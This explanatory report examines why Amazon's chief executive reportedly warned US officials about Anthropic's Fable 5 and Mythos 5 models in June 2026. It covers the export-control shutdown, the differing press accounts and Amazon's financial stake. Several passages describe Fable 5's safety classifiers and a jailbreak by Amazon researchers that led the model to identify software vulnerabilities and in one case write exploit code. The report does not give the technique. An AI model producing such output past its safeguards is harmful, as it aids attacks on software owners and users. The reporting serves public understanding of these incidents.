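# Why Amazon's Andy Jassy raised concerns about Anthropic's Mythos models with the Trump administration: the explanations offered

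## Amazon, Anthropic and the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two AI models that the San Francisco company Anthropic had released three days earlier. By about ten o'clock that night Anthropic had switched both off for all users worldwide. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The controls followed a warning from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Why Jassy raised the concern remains unsettled. Amazon says it does not share the details of its discussions with governments, and most of the other information comes from unnamed people with a stake in how the story is told.

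### The two companies

Anthropic develops the Claude family of AI models and sells access to businesses and individuals. Co-founder Dario Amodei runs the company. In June 2026 it had just raised $65 billion at a $965 billion valuation and had filed to list its shares. Herrera and Nolan call the export controls an existential threat to a company in that position.

Amazon owns Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud business that rents out computing power over the internet. According to Herrera and Nolan, Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. AWS also rents Anthropic computing power for Claude and sells its own cloud customers access to Anthropic's models.

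### Mythos, Fable and jailbreaks

The Mythos name dates from April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model that it considered too dangerous for general release. The model could find unknown flaws in software, including open-source code that experts had examined for decades, and could combine those flaws into complete attacks without help. Anthropic first gave it to twelve American technology and financial firms, including Amazon, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their own systems before attackers found the same flaws.

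On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Mythos 5, which is more capable in practice because it has fewer safeguards, went only to selected Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 is the version for general use, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, described it as the first model of that tier available to the public.

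Much of the difference between the two versions is due to classifiers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these as smaller AI systems that monitor an exchange and block it when a user requests something potentially harmful or the model starts to produce it. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, then answers in Fable 5's place. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a prompt that got past them would most likely produce something harmless too. Users complained about the refusals. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) even described the new model as blocked from cybersecurity tasks. A reader who took that literally would have seen any cybersecurity output from Fable 5 as a breach.

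A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce output its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks a single behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that the company's own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic also suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it had warned at launch that people would find some.

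In a report, Amazon researchers described getting past Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that led the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Officials and outside security experts disagreed sharply about how dangerous this was.

### Before the order

Anthropic was already in conflict with the administration. In February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its models, and in early March the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models after U.S. government bars it*, attributes the label to Anthropic's refusal to accept contract terms allowing any lawful use without exemptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic sued, and in September a divided appeals panel sided with the Pentagon,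 according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought in November that the full court would probably rehear the case.

Access to Mythos caused new trouble in the spring. The administration had approved Anthropic's list of 111 trusted organisations, many of them overseas, that were to receive the model. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China, according to *Washington Post* reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. According to the White House account in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the June order, over a foreign recipient with Chinese ties. A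 person close to Anthropic agreed that the company had cut off a global telecommunications firm but said the threat had not been necessary.

The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 launched. So when Jassy gave his warning, at least one agency already wanted the controls that were imposed on Anthropic. This makes it harder to infer his intentions from the result.

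Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said that the company had notified officials several times of the planned 9 June release and that they did not object. On Thursday 11 June, two days after the launch, Jassy spoke to Bessent, who had been leading the administration's response to Mythos because of what AI-driven attacks might do to the financial system. Accounts differ on how that conversation came about.

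### The export-control order

Export controls restrict who may receive a technology. They apply most naturally to goods, software and technical documents that cross a border, but a company like Anthropic typically keeps its models on servers in the United States and lets customers abroad use them over the internet. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability.

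The rules also apply when a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States, which the law treats as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. On the government's reading, letting a French tourist use Fable 5 in a Chicago hotel would have counted as an export to France.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed the controls through an "is informed" letter, which Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes as a way to notify one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence to export something. Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. From then on, it needed government approval before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5 anywhere in the world. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties.

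The order would have let Americans keep using both models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off. The company publicly called the affair a misunderstanding, but Lutnick seems to have understood the order's effect. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived*, Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter meant taking the models offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

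If the official is right, the nationality rule was mainly a way to force a recall. Concern about foreign users may also have played a part. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company.

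The order's legal basis was weak, or at least untested. A person using Fable 5 receives only answers to prompts and never sees the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a "release" of technology, especially since the department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Lutnick had also relied on a provision about military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order applied to foreigners of every nationality. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the department's undersecretary for export controls, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

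The US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use. Jassy therefore had no precedent that would have led him to expect a worldwide shutdown within about a day, though he almost certainly knew how tense relations between Anthropic and the administration were. Herrera and Nolan leave open whether he expected his comments to lead to the controls.

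### Two accounts of 12 June

Officials say they tried persuasion first. One told Axios that the administration spoke with Anthropic for hours early on Friday but failed to persuade the company to pull its latest model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, summarises a similar account that senior White House officials gave Politico. The officials said the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to work with them, and that on one call Bessent told Amodei he was making a bad decision. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on AI, said on the record that the administration asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, that Amodei declined to do either, and that the government then reluctantly issued the order.

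According to a person close to Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without further details. A source familiar with the company told Nolan that Anthropic had received no earlier word of such a threat. Anthropic's leaders then argued by phone that the bypass was relatively simple and exposed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems, and that other models could do the same things. A person close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

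Despite their different tones, both accounts have Anthropic arguing that the finding does not justify withdrawing the models. The company said the same publicly that evening, when it objected to recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people over one narrow jailbreak. An official could hear that as a flat refusal, but Anthropic saw it as a technical objection, which was reasonable if there was little to fix.

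The accounts do conflict about Friday morning. Hours of talks early that day are hard to reconcile with a 1 p.m. call that came as a surprise, unless the earlier conversations were so vague that Anthropic's side did not recognise them as a warning. The complaint about missing details is also somewhat overstated. Anthropic said that the letter gave no specifics of the security concern, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay, written after Bloomberg had published the text, likewise found no explanation of which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. But by the time Anthropic issued its statement that night, officials had described the jailbreak to it orally and the company had read a report that it believed to be the basis of the order. Herrera and Nolan add that Amazon had promptly told Anthropic of the finding. Anthropic may well have lacked a formal explanation, but by evening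 it knew roughly what the concern was.

Neither side is neutral. Sacks, the only participant on the government's side to make the accusation under his own name, had spent months calling Anthropic "woke" and saying it spread fear to shape regulation in its favour. Anthropic had customers and prospective shareholders to reassure.

Willison (2026), in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, describes running a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute around the time of the shutdown. Fable 5 replied as usual just before 9:58 p.m. Eastern. At 9:59 the script got an error message advising the user to switch to Opus 4.8.

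### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend of 13–14 June. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled with the controls still in place. The company wanted to show it had already dealt with the problem, according to the US official who spoke to Axios, but the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged its changes inadequate and prompted it to make more.

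On 26 June a second letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations. It also let foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic use the model again (Axios, 2026, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*). The list had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 stayed under the original restrictions, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

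The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic made Fable 5 available to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Amazon had helped review the evidence, and it joined Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and others in drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is.

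By then, Amazon's odd role in the affair had drawn plenty of comment. Fortune (2026) wondered why a company would "tattle" on a product it partly owned. In June, the technology site Gizmodo published *Why Would Amazon’s CEO Try to Kneecap Anthropic by Tattling to Trump?*, which asked of Jassy's move, "Petty, vindictive, or pragmatic?"

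## What Andy Jassy is reported to have told the government

Whether Jassy acted vindictively or pragmatically depends heavily on what he did. The main news accounts of his calls appeared between 13 and 18 June 2026, and no named participant describes the calls in any of them. The accounts agree that Jassy raised a security concern with senior officials shortly before the export controls, but they agree on little else and differ even on the day.

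### The reports

The Information first reported Jassy's warning on Saturday 13 June, the day after the shutdown, in *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. Two people familiar with the conversations said he was one of several technology leaders who had warned senior officials that week about security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models. According to The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026), which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* article, Jassy told Bessent and other officials that Amazon researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information useful for cyberattacks.

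Reuters then cited its own source in a story that Arab News ran as *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026). The source's account matches The Information's almost phrase for phrase. The two outlets may well have spoken to the same person, so the Reuters story adds less confirmation than it seems to.

Axios reported on 13 June that Amazon had called officials, without mentioning Jassy, and on 15 June that Jassy had called Bessent. The *Financial Times* and a *WIRED* reporter gave accounts that differ from both, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *The Once And Future Fable #3*. Herrera and Nolan published the last and fullest account on 18 June. They interviewed more than half a dozen people on various sides of the dispute, but their description of Jassy's calls comes from two sources familiar with Amazon.

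| Report | Stated source | Day | Contact | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, 13 June | Two people familiar with the conversations | "The last few days" | Jassy's calls with senior officials | Security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models |
| Axios, 13 June | "Sources familiar" | Thursday night | Amazon's call to officials | Amazon's report of a jailbreak |
| Reuters, 14 June | One person familiar with the matter | "This week" | Jassy's approach to senior officials | Security risks in Anthropic's most advanced models |
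| Axios, 15 June | None given | Thursday | Jassy's call to Bessent | Mythos and Fable could be jailbroken |
| *Financial Times*, mid-June | People familiar with the matter | Friday | Jassy's discussion with US officials | Frontier models in general |
| *WIRED*, mid-June | A White House official; a person familiar with the matter | Friday | Jassy's direct call to Bessent, after trying Amodei | Fable 5's vulnerabilities |
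| Herrera and Nolan, 18 June | Two sources familiar with Amazon | Thursday | A scheduled call with White House officials, then a call to Bessent | The Fable 5 jailbreak and all frontier models |

### Thursday or Friday

Thursday 11 June is the better-supported date. Axios, Herrera and Nolan all give that day, and Nolan noted on 14 June that multiple outlets had done so. The *Financial Times* and *WIRED* give Friday.

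Some of this conflict would disappear if Jassy made more than one call, as *The Information*'s wording implies. The *Financial Times* reports that he discussed the matter with "US officials" on Friday, and the passage Mowshowitz quotes does not mention Bessent. Jassy could have spoken to Bessent on Thursday and to others the next day. In that case, only *WIRED*'s White House official places the Bessent call on Friday.

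The pace of events on Friday also counts against that official's account. The Information reports that after Jassy's calls, the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, called senior White House officials to a meeting, where they chose export controls as the simplest way to act against Anthropic. Anthropic says that by 1 p.m. the government was already demanding that it take the models down. Jassy could have set all this off with a call early on Friday morning, but a call on Thursday fits the timing better.

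If Amazon first called on Thursday night, officials had most of a day to check what they had heard before Lutnick's letter went out late on Friday afternoon. If Jassy first called on Friday, they had a few hours.

### How Jassy came to speak to Bessent

In most of the reports, Jassy simply contacted Bessent. Herrera and Nolan write that the whole affair began "almost by accident", based on their sources' account of a call on Thursday between Jassy and White House officials. According to the sources, the call had been scheduled in advance to discuss an unrelated topic, and Jassy brought up the vulnerability that his researchers had found. They said the officials encouraged him to take it directly to Bessent, and he did so the same day.

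This account is consistent with the simpler version, since an official who knew only about the second conversation would naturally say that Jassy had called Bessent directly. But the extra detail makes Jassy look much less like an informer. It came from people close to Amazon, who had a reason to stress the role of accident, because the press had begun asking five days earlier why he would harm a company that Amazon partly owned.

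Even if their account is accurate, the accidental part is fairly small. Jassy chose to mention the finding, and the account doesn't rule out that he already intended to raise it and used a call scheduled about something else to do so. If true, the account does establish that White House officials, not Jassy, picked Bessent as the person to tell.

The administration has the opposite interest. An unsolicited warning from a respected company makes the export controls look like a response to evidence rather than, as critics suspected, a continuation of the government's quarrel with Anthropic. Sacks publicly appealed to the source's credibility when he attributed the finding, without naming Amazon, to a highly credible partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government.

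Accounts also differ on what prompted Jassy to first raise the matter. According to Nolan, a source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, in which case Jassy was answering a question. Hugo Lowell of *WIRED* was told that Amazon found the jailbreak through regular tests, which it runs because Fable 5 operates on Amazon's software. Both could be true if Amazon was already testing the model when officials asked about it.

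### Fable 5 or frontier models in general

The *Journal* and *WIRED* report that Jassy talked about Fable 5. According to the *Financial Times*, he raised broader concerns about what frontier models (the most capable AI systems from any developer) can do, and did not focus on Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy told Bessent about the Fable 5 jailbreak but also stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs.

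Their version is the most plausible, mainly because it explains how the others arose. A source who wanted to emphasise Anthropic's failure would remember the jailbreak, and one who wanted to protect Amazon would remember the general warning. Mowshowitz took the *Financial Times* to mean that Jassy had discussed only broader concerns and left the jailbreak out, but noted that his own anonymous source contradicted this. The newspaper's wording is looser than his reading. It says Jassy discussed "the issue" with officials and raised concerns wider than Anthropic, which he could have done while using Fable 5 as his example.

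Nobody has reported how Jassy divided his time between the two subjects, which matters because Herrera and Nolan's summary would fit two different conversations. He could have given a long warning about AI and cyberattacks, with Fable 5 as the latest example, or complained about Fable 5 and added a polite sentence about other labs at the end.

If Jassy did warn about every lab, officials acted on only part of his warning. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

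It is also unclear whether officials received an accurate account of the technical finding. Mowshowitz asks why they would hear about it from Amazon's chief executive when its chief technology officer could have explained it, and suspects that two non-specialists passed along a wrong impression. That may be true of the call to Bessent, but Axios reported on 13 June that Amazon called officials to share the researchers' report, so the government probably did not have to rely on Jassy's summary. None of the accounts records how serious Jassy told Bessent the flaw was.

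### Whether Anthropic heard first

Security researchers who find a flaw in another company's product usually tell that company privately and give it time to respond before telling anyone else. The call to Bessent would be more hostile if Amazon had not first done this with Anthropic.

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic" before Jassy spoke with the White House. They attribute the story of the scheduled call to their two Amazon sources but state the notification as fact, without giving a source. Anthropic's complaint that it had no advance word does not contradict them, because it concerned the government's view of Fable 5 as a national security threat. Anthropic would not have learned of that view from a technical notice by Amazon's researchers.

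Fable 5 came out on Tuesday 9 June, and Jassy was discussing the flaw with the White House on Thursday. Amazon therefore gave Anthropic at most two days to examine the finding before the government heard of it, and quite possibly only hours.

A person familiar with the matter told *WIRED*'s Lowell that Jassy first tried to call Amodei, who did not pick up, "so" Jassy called the treasury secretary. Mowshowitz finds it unfathomable that Jassy would have gone to the government because Amodei failed to answer quickly. He thinks it more plausible that Jassy wanted to warn Amodei about a call he already meant to make, and that somebody later inserted the word "so" to make the missed call look like the reason.

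This suspicion is reasonable because the story of the missed call resembles a complaint that officials were making generally. On 30 June, Fortune (2026) described anonymous senior officials as repeatedly trying to portray Amodei as aloof and unavailable when the White House called, and noted that Anthropic disputed this. Herrera and Nolan also give a competing explanation, that Jassy went to Bessent because White House officials suggested it. Jassy may still have tried to reach Amodei on Thursday or Friday, but the claim that he went to Bessent because he couldn't reach Amodei looks weak and rests on one unnamed person.

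### The other companies

Axios reported that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, and that these calls together with Amazon's led to the shutdown. In later coverage, The Decoder also reported five companies besides Amazon, but GeekWire counted Amazon among the five. The Information and Reuters give no figure but likewise call Jassy one of several technology leaders who raised concerns.

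None of these outlets names the other companies or describes what they told officials. The companies may have had their own findings or heard about Amazon's, and some may have been Anthropic's competitors. Six companies calling within a single night suggests that the same thing prompted them, possibly officials asking companies for their opinions. But Axios describes the companies as making the calls, and no other outlet has explained the timing.

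Most of the proposed explanations for Jassy's motives concern something specific to Amazon, such as its investment in Anthropic or its rivalry with Google. If five other companies without that history made similar calls on the same night, those explanations become less necessary. This argument rests on a single report, and it would be considerably weaker if the five companies turned out to be direct rivals of Anthropic.

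### What Amazon and Jassy have said since

Amazon has answered questions about the calls with one short statement, which it gave to The Information, Axios, Reuters, Semafor and Fortune over the weekend and to GeekWire on Monday 15 June. The company said that because it is a large cloud provider with public and private customers, "it's not uncommon for governments to seek our counsel on potential security risks". It added that it does not share the details of such discussions.

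Amazon's statement describes what governments commonly do. The company neither confirms nor denies that Jassy spoke to Bessent, that its researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, or that Anthropic came up at all. Reuters noted that Amazon would not confirm having spoken to officials. The phrase "seeks counsel" suggests that the government made the first approach, but Amazon does not claim that this happened in June. Amazon also had several chances to deny the story and did not. For a company facing awkward questions about its own investment, that is modest evidence that some such conversation took place.

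Jassy did not mention the June calls when Amazon held its quarterly conference call with investors on 30 July, and none of the six analysts who put questions asked about them, according to the transcript in StatementDog's *亞馬遜 (AMZN) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). He spoke of Anthropic chiefly as a major customer for Amazon's chips.

Jassy told investors on a call that frontier models were making it easier to find security vulnerabilities, many of which humans had missed, and that this was "obviously concerning" for companies with important data to protect. He said this while introducing AWS Continuum, a new Amazon service that uses frontier models to find and fix such flaws. Later in the call, he said large companies always asked about security now, given "all the noise and the hype" about the risks of the most powerful models.

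That phrase is a little inconsistent with Herrera and Nolan's account, in which Jassy was worried enough about every frontier model to press the point with the treasury secretary. The inconsistency may not mean much, because he was speaking off the cuff seven weeks later and may have meant the publicity rather than the risk. He was also selling a security product when he made both remarks, so they are poor evidence of what he privately believed in June.

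### The call and the shutdown

Jassy decided to call Bessent, but other people, with different information, made the decision to take the models offline. Much of the commentary treats the reasons for the two decisions as the same. None of the accounts describes Jassy asking Bessent to restrict exports or withdraw a product. Cairncross's meeting, the other companies' calls and the government's conversations with Anthropic all took place between Jassy's call and Lutnick's letter.

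Officials have mostly blamed Anthropic's conduct. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the finding seriously and moved to fix it or pause access. Another source told Axios two days later that Anthropic's opening position was that it would do nothing because there was no real issue. On 13 June an official told The Information that the government was unlikely to extend the controls to other AI companies because the directive was specific to Anthropic's response.

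If that is true, Jassy's warning was a necessary step but could easily have ended in a quiet fix. The reported order of events is a serious problem for this account, however. The Information reports that Amodei spoke with officials after Cairncross's meeting, and that when Anthropic argued its case, the government said it had already decided to impose the controls. A source on Anthropic's side gave Axios the same order of events. If the government decided before hearing from Anthropic, it cannot have been reacting to what Anthropic said, unless officials had in mind the disputed talks on Friday morning.

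The government also had reasons unrelated to Amazon, including its suspicions about Chinese access to Mythos and the National Security Agency's reported push for controls before the launch. Jassy does not mention China in any of the accounts. These reasons may explain much of the shutdown without explaining his call.

The severity of the order does not show that Jassy wished Anthropic harm, because he did not write it. Even if the finding was too minor to justify a worldwide shutdown, Jassy could have sincerely passed on a modest concern that officials then inflated. Mowshowitz leans towards a misunderstanding of this kind, though he blames Amazon for presenting its result without proper context. He also allows for a harsher reading, in which the White House was looking for an excuse and Amazon provided one on request. In that case the hostility came from the government, and Jassy may only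 have wanted to help.

### Which version of the call each motive needs

One suggested motive is that Jassy wanted to retaliate against Anthropic, or warn it, over its deals with Amazon's rivals. For this to be true, he must have raised the matter on his own initiative and aimed it at Anthropic. *WIRED*'s account, in which he called Bessent directly about Fable 5, fits this motive best, but only if one ignores the attempt to reach Amodei, because Jassy would have had little reason to call Amodei first if he wanted revenge. Herrera and Nolan's version fits less well but doesn't rule retaliation out. Jassy could have used a scheduled call to do what he already wanted to do, although complaining about every other lab as well would have weakened his complaint about Anthropic.

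The idea that he acted to help Amazon products or investments that compete with Anthropic depends even more on what the call was about. A warning confined to Fable 5 would hurt one competitor, but a warning about all frontier models could lead to restrictions on the whole industry, including models that Amazon sells to its cloud customers and one that, as Jassy told investors in July, it is building. If the *Financial Times* is right about what he emphasised, this explanation also needs a reason why Amazon would gain from general alarm.

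Genuine concern about security is compatible with nearly every account of what Jassy said. That is a weakness of the explanation as well as a strength, because almost nothing in the reporting could count against it. The explanation fits best if Amazon told Anthropic first and Jassy also spoke about other labs' models. It would be less convincing if Amazon went to the government before Anthropic had a chance to respond, and the reported dates don't settle whether that happened.

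Finally, Jassy may have acted because officials had asked for Amazon's view, or to keep the company in good standing with them. The first explanation holds only if Politico's source is right that the request came from the government. The second depends on much less. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy volunteered useful information to the White House, then took it to the treasury secretary when officials suggested it. That is much what one would expect from a chief executive cultivating good relations with officials, though the sources don't give this as his reason.

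## What Amazon stood to lose by harming Anthropic

All the proposed motives answer the same puzzle, which is that Jassy's call seems to have been bad for Amazon. Few commentators spelled out the puzzle, but their reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Amazon gains when Anthropic does well.
2. Telling the treasury secretary about a flaw in Fable 5 risked serious harm to Anthropic.
3. A chief executive does not knowingly harm his own company's investment without a reason.
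4. So Jassy had a reason strong enough to outweigh the harm to Amazon.

Amazon does gain from Anthropic's success, and this is the easiest part of the argument to check because both companies have since published most of the figures. However, a moderate setback at Anthropic would have cost Amazon less than one might assume from the headline sums. The rest of the argument is less certain because it depends on what Jassy expected Bessent to do with the information.

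### The money Amazon had put in

Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023 and had put in $8 billion by the end of 2025, all through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. In April 2026 it agreed to invest $5 billion immediately and perhaps $20 billion more over time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). The $8 billion and the $5 billion make up the $13 billion investment that most news reports cited in June.

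Gizmodo wrote that Amazon had invested "another $25 billion just this past April". That figure adds the $5 billion Amazon was paying to the $20 billion it might pay later. The later money depended on milestones, according to contracts Anthropic filed for its listing (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts the total commitment at up to $33 billion, which is the same $25 billion plus the earlier $8 billion. Gizmodo's number is a fair indication of how much Amazon was willing to invest, but it greatly overstates the cash Amazon had paid.

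The $13 billion figure may have been out of date. In May Anthropic raised $65 billion in its Series H funding round, and the announcement published by GIC, a Singaporean investor that co-led the round, lists $5 billion from Amazon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026) cites the same sum from Amazon's quarterly report. That brought the total to $18 billion by 30 June and left $15 billion of the $20 billion still available. Jassy would have known on 11 June whether Amazon had paid the extra $5 billion, while outsiders had to wait for the quarterly report.

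Amazon had also bought cheaply in April, at a valuation of $350 billion before the new money, while other investors were offering to invest at valuations above $800 billion, according to Bloomberg Government. The May round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, so Amazon's April purchase more than doubled in value on paper within weeks.

### What the stake was worth

A week before Jassy's call, *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's most recent filing valued its stake in Anthropic at $74.2 billion, based on Anthropic's February valuation of $380 billion. Amazon did not disclose what percentage it owned, but outside estimates in the mid-to-high teens made the stake worth roughly $135 billion to $160 billion at Anthropic's new valuation.

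Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) left the share count and price blank when it first appeared on 26 October. An amendment on 17 November put Amazon's holding after the listing at 14.7%, as Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026) reported, and the final version put it at 14.6%. Both figures leave out most of Amazon's convertible notes. An ownership cap, which Amazon chose not to waive for the listing, limits how many notes it can convert at a time. *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon would own 23.6% if it converted them all.

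That higher figure is also a little misleading, because it ignores the new shares Anthropic will owe to others, such as staff with stock options. *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts 18.1 billion shares, including every share the company could have to issue. Amazon's shares and notes together come to about 3.48 billion, or 19% of that total.

The 19% figure is probably the right one to apply to the $965 billion valuation, since private funding rounds usually price a company on the wider share count. In June, an outsider could have reached a similar figure, 19.5%, by dividing Amazon's $74.2 billion by the $380 billion valuation it was based on.

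The table shows how much Amazon's stake would have lost if Anthropic's valuation had fallen by 10%, from $965 billion to $868.5 billion.

| Assumed holding | Value at $965 billion | Loss from a 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Outside estimates in June (about 14% to 17%) | $135–160 billion | $13.5–16 billion |
| Shares held after the listing (14.6%) | $141 billion | $14.1 billion |
| Shares and all notes, on the widest share count (19.2%) | $185 billion | $18.5 billion |
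| Shares and all notes, ignoring other new shares (23.6%) | $228 billion | $22.8 billion |

The last three rows assume that Amazon's percentage was about the same in June as in November. All four rows ignore tax and treat the notes as shares. Treating the notes as shares is safe enough because they convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, far below the $83 at which Anthropic sold its stock to the public, so their value moves almost exactly with the share price.

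On the best estimate, a 10% fall in Anthropic's valuation would have cost Amazon about $18.5 billion, and a return to February's $380 billion about $112 billion. Even after the larger loss, Amazon's stake would have been worth several times what it had paid.

### Whether the stake was "a drop in the bucket"

Gizmodo described Amazon's investment in Anthropic as a drop in the bucket, which is reasonable if it refers to the cash. Amazon spent $54.2 billion on property and equipment, mostly for AI, in the three months to the end of June (Amazon, 2026). That is about four times the $13 billion it was known to have put into Anthropic over three years.

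The remark looks absurd when measured by profit. Amazon's operating income for the same quarter, from its shops, cloud, advertising and other businesses, was $27.5 billion. Its non-operating income was nearly twice as much, $53.4 billion, primarily from paper gains on its stake in Anthropic.

But this profit was an accounting gain that Amazon could not spend. In *Amazon postQ*, Sapariya, Ambhore and Savla (2026) considered operating income the cleaner measure of Amazon's performance. The company's free cash flow for the year to June was negative $7.6 billion despite the gain. Most of the gain probably came before Jassy's call. Nolan reports that Amazon wrote up its stake in the first quarter because of Anthropic's February funding round, and the May round is the obvious cause of the much larger increase in the second. Amazon booked the gain even though Fable 5 was still offline when the quarter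 ended.

Amazon's market value is a better comparison, since it is what shareholders stood to lose. Dividing the company's net income by its earnings per share gives about 10.9 billion shares. Assuming a share price between $200 and $300 in June, Amazon was worth between $2.2 trillion and $3.3 trillion, and a $185 billion stake in Anthropic was 6% to 9% of its value. A 10% fall in Anthropic's valuation would reduce the value of that stake by about $1.70 per Amazon share, less than 1% of the share price. Shares in large companies often move by more than that in a day.

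Whether the stake was too small to matter to Amazon depends on how badly the call might have hurt Anthropic. Amazon's shareholders would barely have noticed a moderate setback, but a collapse would have cost them about $17 a share.

### Cloud contracts and lost sales

Amazon also earns money as a supplier to Anthropic. Fortune (2023) reported that Anthropic agreed, under the 2023 deal, to train and run future models on Amazon-designed chips. Brad Shimmin, an analyst quoted in the article, thought AWS would win business customers if it could offer them Anthropic's models for a third of the cost of running OpenAI's. According to Amazon's results for April to June, Anthropic and OpenAI have both made multiyear commitments to its Trainium AI chips, for several gigawatts of computing capacity.

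In April 2026 Anthropic pledged to spend more than $100 billion with AWS over ten years. Lichtenberg reports that the final prospectus commits it to at least $110 billion between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage", an average of at least $11 billion a year. By the summer AWS had annualized revenue of $169 billion, but its AI business had only just passed $25 billion, so the contract mattered much more to AWS's AI plans than to Amazon as a whole.

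Under the contract, Anthropic owed AWS the money whether or not anyone was using Fable 5, so a short shutdown did not reduce what it had to pay. The public learned this months later, but Amazon had signed the contract and presumably knew its terms on 11 June. AWS would have lost this income only if Anthropic had become unable to pay.

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) put Anthropic's total commitments for computing power at $895.4 billion by November. The company's revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion. Anthropic could meet obligations on that scale only by growing very fast and continuing to raise money, and a government that could switch off its best products threatened both its growth and its fundraising.

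AWS also sells Claude through Bedrock, a service that offers models from many developers, and keeps a fee on those sales. Neither company has published what AWS lost while Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were offline, but an upper limit can be estimated. Anthropic stated in May that its revenue was running at $47 billion a year, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026). Sales through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds made up 48% of its revenue in the first half of the year. At those rates, the three clouds would have sold about $1.1 billion of Claude during the shutdown, which lasted roughly eighteen days. Even if AWS had been due all those sales at full price, losing every one would have cost it less than 3% of its revenue for the quarter.

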